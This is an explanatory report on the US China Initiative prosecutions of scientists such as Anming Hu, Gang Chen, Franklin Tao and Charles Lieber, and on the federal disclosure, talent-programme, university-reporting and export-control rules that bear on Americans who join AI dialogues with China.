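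Only 19 of the 77 cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. The journalists classed 23 as "research integrity" cases, most of them about undisclosed ties. Research integrity cases made up roughly half of the new cases in 2020.

Other counts are smaller because they rely on the department's page. Bloomberg News found 50 indictments there, about a fifth of which alleged economic espionage. After Guo and colleagues sent the department questions, it removed 17 cases and 39 defendants from the page and added two cases.

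In the journalists' count of 148 defendants, 53 people's cases had ended, and 40 of them, about three-quarters, had pleaded guilty or lost at trial. Critics often say that only about a quarter of the defendants were convicted. That figure is misleading because it includes 95 people who still faced charges, 71 of whom were in unknown places or in countries that would not extradite them.

Prosecutors had a much worse record against academics. Seven of those cases had ended in dismissal or acquittal, and six in a guilty plea or conviction. That count includes Anming Hu's acquittal but predates the outcomes for Gang Chen, Franklin Tao and Charles Lieber.

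### Anming Hu

Hu, a Chinese-born Canadian citizen, researched nanotechnology at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville. In February 2020 prosecutors charged him with three counts of wire fraud and three of making false statements. They said he had hidden a part-time post at Beijing University of Technology while working on NASA projects. Congress bars NASA from paying for joint work with China or Chinese-owned companies, and universities must certify that they comply. Prosecutors argued that Hu's silence caused his university to give NASA a false assurance, and that he had therefore obtained NASA's money by fraud.

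At the trial in June 2021, an FBI agent admitted using false information to put Hu on a no-fly list, according to the Knoxville News Sentinel. The agent had also tried to recruit Hu as an informant. The jury deadlocked. Prosecutors wanted a second trial, but in September Judge Thomas Varlan acquitted Hu on every count. He held that no rational jury could find that Hu had intended to defraud NASA, which had received the research it paid for. The university gave Hu his job back in 2022.

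### Gang Chen

Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a naturalised American, was arrested on 14 January 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration. As Yu summarises the indictment, prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, failing to report a foreign bank account and making a false statement. They accused him of hiding advisory posts and other Chinese ties from the Department of Energy when he applied for a grant. They also pointed to $19 million from a university in Shenzhen, but MIT's president replied that the money supported a collaboration with MIT, not Chen personally.

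The criminal complaint quoted notes that Chen had e-mailed himself about promoting Chinese collaboration and the importance of innovation to China. Prosecutors treated the notes as a clue to his motives. His supporters thought they looked like a record of someone else's remarks at a meeting.

Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen in January 2022, admitting that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, according to the law firm Dechert's *Department of Justice “China Initiative” Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*. Energy Department officials had reportedly told prosecutors that the application did not require Chen to disclose the posts, and that knowing about them would not have changed the decision. Yu quotes Chen as saying afterwards, "You're treated like a spy." Chen later joined the board of the Asian American Scholar Forum and campaigned against the programme's return.

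### Franklin Tao

Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was the first professor charged under the programme. The investigation began with accusations from a visiting scholar who was angry about credit for a paper. In August 2019 prosecutors accused Tao of hiding a full-time post at Fuzhou University while he worked on research for the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation. As in Hu's case, they argued that a scientist who conceals a Chinese job from his university defrauds the agencies that fund him.

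In April 2022 a jury convicted Tao on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement, and acquitted him on four others. Judge Julie Robinson threw out the fraud convictions that September because prosecutors had not shown that he deprived the agencies of money or property. She upheld the false-statement conviction but sentenced him to time served, and said this was not an espionage case.

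In July 2024, a federal appeals court voted two to one to overturn Tao's last remaining conviction, for leaving his Chinese post off an annual form for his university. A false statement is a crime only if it is "material", meaning capable of influencing a government decision. The majority found no evidence that either agency had a pending funding decision that the form could have affected. The university had already dismissed Tao, and he sued it in 2025.

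### Charles Lieber

Lieber, who is not of Chinese descent, was chair of Harvard's chemistry department. He had signed a contract with Wuhan University of Technology under the Thousand Talents programme, which the Chinese state uses to recruit scientists from abroad. The contract offered up to $50,000 a month, living expenses and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory.

Prosecutors charged Lieber with lying about the programme to Defense Department investigators and causing Harvard to mislead the National Institutes of Health, charges that required no complicated fraud theory. They added tax charges over undeclared income and an unreported Chinese bank account. He had told FBI agents in a recorded interview that he took some of the money in cash.

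A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber on all six counts in December 2021. In April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in jail, six months of house arrest, a $50,000 fine and $33,600 in restitution to the IRS. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets. He has since moved to a Tsinghua University graduate school in Shenzhen.

The conviction became the defenders' favourite example. *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, an article in the conservative Michigan Star attacking the decision to end the programme, mentions it ahead of eight other successes from 2021. The case involved a serious lie about a large sum of money, but it is weak evidence of technology theft.

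### The National Institutes of Health inquiries

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for most federally funded medical research. In August 2018, before the China Initiative began, NIH director Francis Collins warned more than 10,000 institutions about foreign influence. NIH staff then wrote to universities and hospitals about individual scientists, listing foreign grants, posts and talent contracts that the scientists seemed to have left out of their applications.

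NIH did not employ the scientists, so it could not dismiss them. But it could demand grant money back or refuse to accept a scientist on future grants, and a research hospital may depend on NIH for hundreds of millions of dollars. Many employers acted quickly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, for example, moved to dismiss three scientists in 2019 after receiving letters from NIH.

Michael Lauer, the official who ran the inquiries, reported in June 2020 that NIH was looking into 189 scientists at 87 institutions, and that 54 had resigned or lost their jobs. By March 2023, Jeffrey Mervis reported in *Science*, NIH had sent letters about 246 scientists, and 103 of them had lost their jobs. More than a fifth of the 246 could not apply for NIH funding for up to four years. About 81% identified as Asian, and 91% of the collaborations in question were with people in China.

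NIH's inquiries did far more damage to academics than the prosecutions did. Institutions found nothing to support NIH's suspicions in only 14 of the 246 cases, so most of the letters were not mistakes. Some of the conduct was serious, such as taking two salaries for the same hours or sending confidential grant applications to China. But a confirmed omission could also be minor, and no court tested whether dismissal was a fair response. A scientist who resigned under pressure had no chance to persuade a jury or to have a judge rule the omission immaterial.

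### Theft, deterrence and the charge of profiling

The case for the programme starts with real thefts. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, tried to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies, and was sentenced to 20 years in prison in 2022. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign that combines hacking, theft by employees and technology transfer disguised as collaboration. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, lists 152 suspected incidents, nearly three-quarters of them between 2010 and 2020. CSIS cautions that some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

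Some academics also did serious wrong. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatologist at Ohio State University, admitted lying to obtain NIH grants while he had Chinese funding, and was sentenced to 37 months in prison. A few prison terms like that may well have persuaded other scientists to fill in their forms properly. Andrew Lelling, the US attorney whose office charged both Lieber and Chen, argued in December 2021 that the programme had largely achieved this deterrence. But he also wrote that it had "drifted" and that the department should shut parts of it down to avoid chilling legitimate collaboration. His criticism carries particular weight because the fact sheet lists him as one of the five US attorneys in the programme's working group.

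Critics say the Justice Department was targeting people for their ancestry. Andrew Kim, a lawyer, estimated defendants' ethnicity from their names. His *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (2018) found that people of Chinese descent made up 17% of Economic Espionage Act defendants from 1997 to 2009 and 52% afterwards, so the rise began well before the China Initiative. *Racial Profiling under the Economic Espionage Act*, a Stanford SCCEI research brief based on 384 individual defendants up to 2021, reports that the rise accelerated under the first Trump administration.

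These percentages do not prove profiling. If the Chinese government recruits mainly among people with family or professional ties to China, a fair prosecutor would also charge a disproportionate number of them. Kim could not rule out real differences in offending. His later study for the Committee of 100, a Chinese American civic group, offers better evidence of profiling. MIT Technology Review reported its finding that people of Chinese heritage were more likely than others to be charged under the act and significantly less likely to be convicted. If prosecutors demanded equally strong evidence against everyone, conviction rates should be similar, provided the comparison leaves out fugitives.

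The same study found that just under half of the defendants had allegedly stolen secrets to benefit China, far below the official figures. The gap is partly a matter of definition. The department's figure of more than 90% covered only economic espionage, which by definition involves a foreign government, whereas Kim also counted ordinary thefts for the benefit of a rival company. The department's figure was legitimate for that offence, but politicians who quote it as China's share of all theft of secrets are exaggerating.

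The evidence supports the critics on the grant cases and the defenders on theft. But the theft prosecutions didn't depend on the programme. Belgium extradited Xu before the programme began, and in January 2026, almost four years after it ended, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI chip and software secrets to benefit China.

### Why the programme ended and what the department kept

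Matthew Olsen, who took over the Justice Department's National Security Division in late 2021, soon began reviewing the China Initiative. By then the department had lost or abandoned high-profile cases against Chinese-born scientists (Roll Call, *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech enabled threats*, 2022). On 23 February 2022, in his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen announced that the programme was "not the right approach". He said that grouping cases under that name had helped create a harmful perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He also acknowledged scientists' complaints about the grant cases, but insisted that genuine security concerns had driven the department's work.

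The *Washington Examiner*'s *Biden DOJ scuttles Trump's China crackdown amid criticism* (2022) emphasises who wanted this result: Democrats, hundreds of professors, left-wing activists and the Chinese Communist Party. Beijing benefited from the argument, but that doesn't explain why Judge Varlan acquitted Hu or why the Energy Department's evidence undermined the case against Chen.

Olsen replaced the programme with a strategy that also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea. The department kept its prosecutions of espionage, trade-secret theft, hacking and export-control violations, and its enforcement of FARA. It did not give up grant cases either, and Tao went on trial the following month. Olsen changed how the department would choose them:

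- The National Security Division would supervise these cases actively.
- Its lawyers would weigh the evidence that the scientist meant to deceive, whether the omission was material, and whether the case had a link to national or economic security.
- They would consider civil or administrative penalties as an alternative to prosecution.
- A scientist who voluntarily corrected an earlier omission and settled any inquiry with the agency would be less likely to face charges.

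Hu and Chen might never have faced charges under these tests. But the tests are a policy on prosecutorial discretion, and a later administration can change them. A commentary for Reuters Legal News noted that the department had published no official guidelines and predicted that criminal cases would continue.

Some lawyers think the programme has in effect returned. Robert Fisher, a former prosecutor who had defended Chen, told a meeting of the Asian American Scholar Forum in June 2026 that "we are clearly in an era of China Initiative 2.0". He added that most of the investigations had not yet led to charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). Clay Zhu, a California lawyer, said the authorities now preferred civil enforcement, which attracts less attention. Both men represent people under investigation, so they see the cases that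 worry scientists most. Private inquiries are hard to count, and neither man gave a number.

Unlike the cases of Hu and Tao, the recent criminal cases that Samson describes did not concern omissions from grant forms. Youhuang Xiang, a researcher at Indiana University, pleaded guilty to smuggling E. coli material from China and was deported after four months in detention. Eileen Wang, a former mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty to acting as an illegal agent of the Chinese government.

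### Attempts in Congress to bring it back

Republicans have tried both stand-alone bills and instructions attached to the annual spending law for the Justice Department.

| Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|
| Instructions with the 2024 and 2025 spending bills | Congress left them out of the final laws |
| H.R. 1398, introduced in March 2023 | Passed the House in September 2024, then lapsed without a Senate vote |
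| Instruction with the 2026 spending bill | A House committee approved it in September 2025, and negotiators dropped it in January 2026 |
| S. 672, introduced in February 2025 | In the Senate Judiciary Committee |
| H.R. 1468, introduced in February 2025 | Through committee, with no House vote on record by early December 2026 |

The 2026 instruction came closest to taking effect, because it was attached to a bill that Congress had to pass in some form. The House Appropriations Committee approved the package 34 to 28. Its chairman, Tom Cole of Oklahoma, defended the instruction as necessary to counter Chinese theft (Samson, *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*, 2026). Representative Judy Chu and Senator Mazie Hirono, both Democrats, reminded colleagues that Congress had rejected the idea in each of the two previous years (*Letter to Appropriators to Oppose China Initiative Directive*).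 More than 80 civil rights groups also objected. President Trump signed the spending law on 23 January without the instruction (Asian American Scholar Forum, *Chemistry World Features AASF & Board Member Professor Gang Chen*, 2026).

H.R. 1468 is technically still pending. Its sponsor is Lance Gooden, the Texas Republican who also wrote to the Justice Department about AI infrastructure campaigns. The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill 14–9 in March 2026, according to Capitol Releases' *Gooden Bill Targeting CCP Espionage, IP Theft Advances to House Floor*. It and the Senate bill will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of the House floor agenda.

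Bill Sponsor's *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025) would set up a "CCP Initiative" for six years with its own resources. The department would have to keep the initiative separate from its work on other hostile states, which would reverse Olsen's main change. The bill also revives the phrase "non-traditional collector" and defines it as someone outside the intelligence profession who collects sensitive technologies and information "on behalf of, or for the benefit of" a foreign government or its agents. Someone can benefit a government without taking orders from it, so the definition is wider than the test for a foreign agent. The bill would not create a new crime, but it would direct investigators toward certain groups, including university researchers.

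### What resembles a dialogue and what does not

None of the four professors faced charges for attending a meeting, signing a statement or briefing an official. Hu and Tao allegedly held second jobs in China, and Lieber had a contract worth far more than the cost of travel. By contrast, the professor who went to Shanghai for three days has no Chinese salary, laboratory or bank account.

Chen's case resembles the situation of an American who joins unofficial AI talks. Prosecutors treated advisory roles and professional contacts as ties that he should have disclosed, and they used his private notes to suggest a motive. People who attend dialogues take notes on what Chinese officials want, and some may accept an honorary title or a seat on an advisory board. Chen's case ended before any court ruled on whether such ties were enough to support the charges, so it sets no precedent for either side.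 But it shows that a note reading "promote cooperation on AI safety" would be safer with the speaker's name and the date beside it.

Her $4,000 fare could also cause trouble. If the rules required her to report it and she forgot, prosecutors would struggle to prove a crime, since they must show that she knew her statement was false. They would also have to show that the omission could have affected a federal decision, and the last charge against Tao failed on that point. Her position would be much worse if an investigator asked who had paid and she falsely named an American foundation. That would resemble what Lieber did, on a smaller scale, and the rulings in favour of Hu and Tao would not help her much.

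Those rulings may also protect scientists less now. Hu and Tao defeated the fraud charges partly because the agencies had received the research they paid for. In May 2025, in a case about a painting contractor, the Supreme Court held that someone who obtains a contract through a material lie can be guilty of wire fraud even without intending to cause a financial loss. A prosecutor could now argue that the same applies to a grant. The lie would still have to be material and deliberate, so the outcome would depend heavily on exactly what the form asked the applicant to disclose.

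## What federally funded scientists must disclose

Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen partly because the Energy Department's application had not required him to list his advisory posts, as today's forms would. On 14 January 2021, the day of Chen's arrest, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directed the agencies that fund research to make their disclosure rules clearer and more consistent. The Biden administration kept the memorandum and spent three years developing disclosure forms based on it. Scientists now have a better idea of what to report, which makes omissions harder to excuse.

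These research security rules apply to people who seek federal research money, so a think-tank analyst who has no federal research award can go to Shanghai without filling in any of the forms.

### The two federal forms

A presidential memorandum binds agencies, not professors, so a professor's duty to disclose comes from the grant application she signs. Federal Register's *Request for Comments* (2024) quotes the memorandum's instruction that agencies "should standardize forms" and explain them clearly. In February 2024, the White House science office (OSTP 2024) required agencies to use two common forms, with some exceptions.

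Federally funded scientists must submit a biographical sketch, which covers their training and positions. The National Science Foundation's *NSPM-33 Implementation Guidance* (2024) includes academic, professional and institutional appointments "whether or not remuneration is received", even if they are part-time or voluntary.

The other form covers "current and pending (other) support", meaning the resources a researcher has or expects for her research. These count whether or not the source is foreign and whether or not the money goes through her university. Laboratory space, equipment and students on someone else's payroll can all count. *In the Shadow of NSPM33*, a presentation on the forms, gives a $5,000 threshold for in-kind contributions and adds that they must require a commitment of time. For each resource, the researcher states the source, the value, the months of work per year and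 any overlap with the project she wants the agency to fund.

The scientist also certifies that the information is accurate and complete. She agrees in the *Common Form for Current and Pending (Other) Support* to update the information whenever the agency asks, before or during the award. Even a critic of the China Initiative could accept most of these requirements, since an agency needs to know whether a scientist has promised the same months to two funders.

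### The ban on malign talent programmes

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 went beyond disclosure by barring agencies from funding a proposal if a "covered individual" on it takes part in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. A covered individual is someone who contributes substantively to the research and whom the agency designates as covered. Each must certify, when she applies and every year of the award, that she is not in such a programme. According to the University of California's *Malign Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs (MFTRP)*, her university must certify that it has told her about the requirement and that she has complied.

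Despite the word "programme", the definition in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* also covers a single position or activity. It has two parts, and an arrangement must meet both.

The first part concerns the bargain. A foreign government, or an organisation based in or tied to a foreign country, must give the person some form of compensation. That includes cash and research funding, but also free foreign travel and honorific titles. In exchange, at least one of these must apply:

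1. The person transfers non-public information or materials without authority, and these belong to a US entity or come from federally funded research.
2. The person must recruit trainees or researchers into the same programme, position or activity.
3. The person sets up a laboratory or company, or takes a job or appointment, in breach of a federal award's standard terms.
4. The person cannot end the contract except in extraordinary circumstances.
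5. The arrangement limits the person's ability to carry out a federal award, or requires work that substantially duplicates one.
6. The person must apply for and win grants from the foreign government, with the foreign institution as recipient.
7. The person must leave the American employer or funding agency out of acknowledgements, contrary to its rules.
8. The person must hide the arrangement from the agency or employer.
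9. The person has a conflict of interest or of commitment that breaks the award's terms.

The second part concerns the sponsor, which must be a "foreign country of concern", an organisation based in one, or an institution or programme on lists that the Pentagon keeps under Section 1286 of the 2019 defence act. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of State can add others.

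Every Chinese university meets the second part of the definition, so whether an AI dialogue counts as a malign programme depends on what the participant does in exchange for compensation. A free flight to Shanghai is compensation, but attending a meeting and saying what one thinks is not among the nine listed items, so an ordinary trip does not count.

The terms of the invitation could change that. Many dialogues forbid participants to quote each other, but that rule alone doesn't meet this definition. The arrangement would meet it if the Chinese host paid for the trip and required the Americans to hide their attendance from their universities. An organiser whose own travel depends on bringing other American researchers has a less obvious problem, because the act covers people who must recruit researchers into an "activity". Congress was probably thinking of schemes that pay members to sign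 up colleagues. Applying the phrase to a conference delegation would be a stretch, but the wording allows it.

The act also requires researchers to disclose contracts with foreign talent recruitment programmes that are not malign. Oklahoma State University's *Foreign Talent Recruitment Programs* reproduces the White House definition of these programmes, which is also broad and again counts free travel and honorific titles as compensation. A scientist who accepts a title from a Chinese institute may therefore have to disclose the arrangement even if nothing in it is forbidden.

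### What the CHIPS Act leaves free

Congress wrote some protection for ordinary scientific contact into the same law. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's policy on malign programmes may not prohibit:

- scholarly presentations and publications about scientific information that no other law controls;
- international conferences, exchanges and research projects that involve "open and reciprocal exchange of scientific information" and aim to advance international scientific understanding;
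- advising a foreign student, or writing a recommendation at the student's request;
- other international activities that the head of the agency approves.

The protection does not apply if the activity is funded, organised or managed by an institution or talent programme on the Section 1286 lists. The same lecture may therefore be protected at one Chinese university but not at another.

A closed AI dialogue also fits the second item awkwardly. A public workshop on testing AI models would qualify. An off-the-record meeting is reciprocal but hard to call open, and a statement on red lines for AI is closer to diplomacy than to science, so an agency could reasonably decide either way. Even if a meeting falls outside the protected list, it isn't forbidden unless it also meets the definition of a malign programme.

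The list also doesn't excuse anyone from disclosure. It limits what funding agencies may prohibit under one policy, but doesn't stop a dean from refusing a professor permission to travel or a congressional committee from asking her questions. The act separately requires agencies to apply the rules without targeting or stigmatising people for their race, ethnicity or national origin. That responds to a main complaint about the China Initiative, but does little for a scientist whose university becomes cautious on its own.

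### How the agencies differ

Agencies' practices still differ despite the common forms. NSF has used the forms since May 2024. A university that discovers that a lead researcher on a current grant left out support she had when she applied must tell NSF within 30 days.

NIH adopted the common forms only in January 2026, but it already asked for more documents. Its applicants must supply copies of contracts for foreign appointments and jobs, with translations where necessary. Researchers also need NIH approval before they move a significant part of a project abroad, which under NIH's definition can include working with scientists at a foreign site if the work is expected to lead to a joint paper.

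Since 2019 the Energy Department has barred its employees and the contractors who staff its national laboratories from joining talent programmes run by countries it considers a risk, including China. An AI researcher at one of those laboratories therefore works under stricter rules than a university colleague with an Energy Department grant.

Military funders assess risk as well as requiring disclosure. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, uses NSF's version of the forms and applies a Pentagon decision matrix to decide which proposals need changes because of foreign ties, according to COGR's *Quick Reference Table of Current and Upcoming Federal Agency Requirements/Tools*. Filling out the form completely protects a scientist from an accusation of lying, but she can still lose an award if the agency objects to what she disclosed.

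### What universities must report

Universities have a separate duty to report foreign gifts and contracts, which Congress first imposed in 1986, according to the House Education and Workforce Committee's *Defending Education Transparency and Ending Rogue Regimes Engaging in Nefarious Transactions* (2025). Section 117 of the Higher Education Act requires a university to tell the Education Department about gifts and contracts from one foreign source that are worth $250,000 or more, alone or combined, in a calendar year.

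Section 117 applies to universities that receive $250,000 or more from a foreign source, so it seldom matters when a Chinese university buys a professor's plane ticket for a single trip. It would matter if a Chinese partner gave an American university $300,000 to run an annual dialogue. Universities that receive NSF grants must also meet a lower NSF threshold, reporting support of $50,000 or more from sources associated with China and the other countries of concern.

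The penalties under Section 117 are light. The government can sue to make a university comply, and a university that knowingly broke the rule must pay the cost of enforcement. In its *NAS Statement on the Deterrent Act*, the National Association of Scholars, which wants tougher rules, calls this a central flaw. It also cites a University of Maryland professor who took $125,000 from the Chinese company Alibaba, an amount below the reporting threshold.

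President Trump tried to give the law more force in April 2025 with Executive Order 14282. The order required the Education Department to demand fuller information about the source and purpose of foreign money, and linked compliance to federal grants. That year the department opened investigations into Harvard, Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Michigan. It launched a new reporting portal in January 2026 and now works with the State Department on the disclosures, according to FDD Action's *Deterrent Act National Security Fact Sheet* (2026). CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* describes a State Department crackdown on universities that accept money from organisations on US government watch lists.

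Harvard's experience shows that a university can face trouble over money it has reported. In July 2026 the Justice Department opened a civil rights inquiry after an audit of the university's foreign funding disclosures found several gifts from sources in China, according to Rowe's *DOJ probing Harvard over 'China-based' financial aid programs* (2026). The department is investigating whether Harvard allowed Chinese donors to create scholarships that exclude Americans, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration opens investigation into Harvard's financial aid for international students* (2026). That is a legitimate question about discrimination, but a university lawyer who reads about the case may decide that refusing Chinese money is simpler than reporting it.

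The DETERRENT Act would lower the general reporting threshold to $50,000 and require universities to report any sum from a country of concern, according to Senator Tillis's office (*The DETERRENT Act*). According to FDD Action (2026), the bill would also require certain staff and faculty to report their own foreign gifts and contracts, limit universities' contracts with countries of concern, and fine universities that failed to comply. If the bill became law, the university might have to report the professor's $4,000 fare, which it currently leaves out.

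In the House debate, an opponent complained that the bill would cover "a cup of coffee or a doughnut" (Congressional Record, 2025). The speaker also noted that the Education Department, which would have to process the reports, had just lost half its staff. Supporters have good reason to want a lower threshold, because $125,000 is a lot of money to one laboratory. Their case for a threshold of zero is weaker, because reports of meals and conference bags would make useful information harder to find, and every Chinese guest would create paperwork.

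### Defence money and the Pentagon's list

Congress often includes research security measures in its annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, continues a ban tied to the Section 1286 list of institutions. The Association of American Universities' *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes it as restricting funding "if an individual receives support" from a listed entity. A scientist with Pentagon funding would need to know whether a plane ticket from a listed university counts as support before accepting it.

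Congress left a much broader measure out of that act. The SAFE Research Act, which Representative Moolenaar offered as an amendment, would have blocked a scientist's federal research awards even if only a research collaborator was affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" (Moolenaar (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8*). COSSA's *ICYMI* reports that researchers and universities would have had to sever such ties for at least five years before receiving funding.

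According to the American Institute of Physics, university groups argued that the Pentagon's project-by-project reviews were better, partly because some collaborations show Americans where China is ahead. They also complained that Congress had not carefully debated the bill. Universities have an interest in keeping grants and partners, but they were right that a rule based on affiliation treats a weapons researcher the same as someone who once taught a summer course.

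The defense bill for fiscal year 2027 was still unfinished in early December 2026. The House passed its version 216 to 212 in July, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version, mainly because of the war in Iran (Lee 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The Jerusalem Post's *US-Israel defense, intelligence proposals likely to be dropped from NDAA* reports that negotiators had not published a compromise text. Section 220 of the Senate committee's version would replace several overlapping provisions with one permanent Pentagon research security programme. According to AAU, it would also require every university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research funding to have a chief research security officer.

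Without waiting for the new bill, the Pentagon in August ordered 30 universities to examine their partnerships with foreign, mostly Chinese, universities and military training institutions (ABC News, *Pentagon orders audit of 30 universities' partnerships with foreign institutions*, 2026). Universities that refused risked losing their federal funding (Peck, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, 2026).

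By October, the Pentagon said, all 30 audited universities had dealt with their ties to institutions on the July 2026 version of the Section 1286 list. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reports more than 80 termination-related actions, including some precautionary ones that concerned institutions not on the list. The Pentagon then praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum. That praise gives other universities a reason to cut lawful ties too, and losing a dialogue with a Chinese partner would hurt them less than losing a defence contract.

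| Measure | Main effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSPM-33 and the common forms | Standard disclosures in grant applications | In force |
| CHIPS Act rules on malign programmes | Bar participants from federal research awards | Law |
| Section 117 | Universities report foreign money from $250,000 | Law |
| Executive Order 14282 | Stricter enforcement of Section 117 | In force, though a president can revoke it |
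| DETERRENT Act | Lower thresholds, with none for China | Proposal; passed the House in March 2025 |
| 2026 defence act, Section 215 | Restricts Pentagon funding for people with support from listed institutions | Law |
| SAFE Research Act | Bars awards because of a scientist's or collaborator's affiliations | Proposal; left out of the 2026 defence act |
| Senate 2027 defence bill, Section 220 | Permanent Pentagon research security programme | Proposal; approved in committee |

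Any proposal still pending in early January will lapse.

### How an omission becomes a penalty

Most omissions are discovered through public documents. For example, someone may notice that a paper acknowledges funding from a Chinese agency, or that a Chinese university lists the scientist as a visiting professor, when her grant application omits this. Her home university then asks her for an explanation. If she forgot a minor appointment, it may just correct the form.

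The funding agency can also demand copies of the contracts. Under the CHIPS Act, it can remove the scientist from the project, or reduce, suspend or end the award, if her foreign obligations interfere with the work or duplicate it. The agency must prove its allegations to the same standard as a civil plaintiff. It should let the scientist respond and appeal before it takes final action, but only "as practicable". A separate 2021 law lets agencies reject applications and cut off funding when a researcher knowingly fails to disclose research support.

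Debarment is worse, because it normally shuts a person out of grants and contracts across the federal government, usually for up to three years. That may be long enough for a scientist who runs a laboratory to lose its staff and equipment.

The government can also sue under the False Claims Act, a civil law against people who obtain federal money through false statements. It can recover three times its loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The falsehood must be material, but the government doesn't have to prove intent to cheat. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough, so a scientist who signs the form without reading it could be liable. Private whistleblowers, including colleagues, can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

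Universities and hospitals have paid most of the publicly known settlements. Stanford agreed in 2023 to pay $1.9 million over allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign research funding for 12 professors in 16 grant proposals. The Cleveland Clinic agreed in 2024 to pay $7.6 million over allegations that it had failed to disclose an employee's support from other sources on NIH grants. Neither settlement established liability. Both concerned research funding rather than conference travel, so they are poor predictors of what a dialogue participant would face, but they help explain why a university's lawyers may want to know about every trip.

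A criminal charge still requires a deliberate and material lie, as it did under the China Initiative, but the common forms make it easier to prove that a lie was deliberate. The certification cites the criminal law on false statements, so a scientist who signed it would struggle to argue that she thought it was a formality.

Faculty usually have to report outside work and income under their university's own policy, and a professor may breach that policy even when the federal form is correct. The university can then punish the professor, whatever the government decides. Punishment can include dismissal, as it did after the NIH inquiries.

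### What the professor has to report

So far the professor who went to Shanghai has accepted only a $4,000 fare, but suppose her hosts later offer her more.

**Paid travel.** A scientist whose hosts pay her fare probably doesn't have to list it on the federal forms. Under federal guidance, researchers need not disclose travel to a conference or workshop, but they must disclose travel to carry out research if it involves a commitment of time. Her fare is also below the $5,000 threshold for in-kind support. But her university will probably ask about it under its travel or outside-activity rules, perhaps before she leaves. If she spends two extra days helping her hosts with an experiment, it is less clear whether she can leave the trip off the federal forms. If she has an NIH grant, she would also have to check a separate rule on sponsored travel, which exempts money from American universities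 but not from foreign ones.

If the university pays her a $1,000 honorarium for a lecture, the money is income rather than research support, so it would not normally go on the current and pending support form. She has to declare it to the tax authorities and, under most universities' rules, to her employer. A series of paid lectures may count as consulting or a position, but there is no fixed number at which this happens. If the work includes research, it belongs on the federal form.

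**An unpaid advisory title.** If the Chinese university appoints her to an advisory board, she should list the position on the biographical sketch in her next NSF application even though it is unpaid, because voluntary appointments count. Her university will probably want to know too. It is less clear whether she must list an honorary title with no duties, or membership of one conference's programme committee. Listing a doubtful title takes one line on a form, whereas she might have to explain an omission years later. She should also read the letter of appointment, since a title counts as compensation under the malign programme definition.

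A federally funded scientist must list a visiting professorship on her biographical sketch even if it is unpaid. If it comes with a research grant, a laboratory or students, she must report these as current and pending support, together with the time she will spend. Her university will need to approve the arrangement, and NSF can ask for the contract. The White House guidelines on talent programmes generally exclude sabbaticals and visiting scholar posts, unless they are funded, organised or managed by an institution or programme on the Section 1286 lists. But this exclusion would offer her little protection if the contract required her to recruit American researchers or to apply for Chinese grants through the host. Her university's lawyers, and possibly NSF, would need to review those clauses before she signed.

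No general federal rule requires a federally funded scientist to report a paper just because a co-author works in China. The biographical sketch in a grant application asks for a selection of work that shows she is qualified, so she can leave the paper out. But if the paper comes from her NSF project, she should describe the collaboration in her annual report to the foundation. If the NIH funded the work, she might have needed permission before it began.

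The acknowledgements in a joint paper are the most likely source of trouble for a federally funded scientist. If her Chinese co-author acknowledges a Chinese state grant, a reader may assume that it supported her too. She has to report the grant if it paid for her part of the research or gave her resources, but not if it paid only her co-author's salary. The forms have no instructions for a shared dataset or computer time that the grant paid for and both authors used. A sentence in the paper stating which grant supported which author would answer most of the questions an investigator might ask.

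## Limits on technical discussion, listed institutions and travel

Export controls restrict what Americans share at a dialogue. Unlike grant forms, which cover what a scientist receives, they apply to every American there, including a think-tank analyst who has never applied for a federal grant. Most talk about AI safety needs no licence. The main risks are sharing unpublished technical detail and dealing with Chinese partners that the US government has blacklisted.

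### How a conversation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover commercial goods, software and technology with possible military uses. "Technology" includes know-how, so a traveler can take it abroad without carrying files or equipment. Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* defines the release of technology to include "oral or written exchanges with a foreign person", in the United States or abroad.

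An American who explains to a Chinese engineer in Shanghai how to make an advanced chip has exported technology to China. If they are both in Boston, the law treats the explanation as a "deemed export" to the engineer's country of nationality, as Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains. Green-card holders don't count as foreign persons under this rule, wherever they were born.

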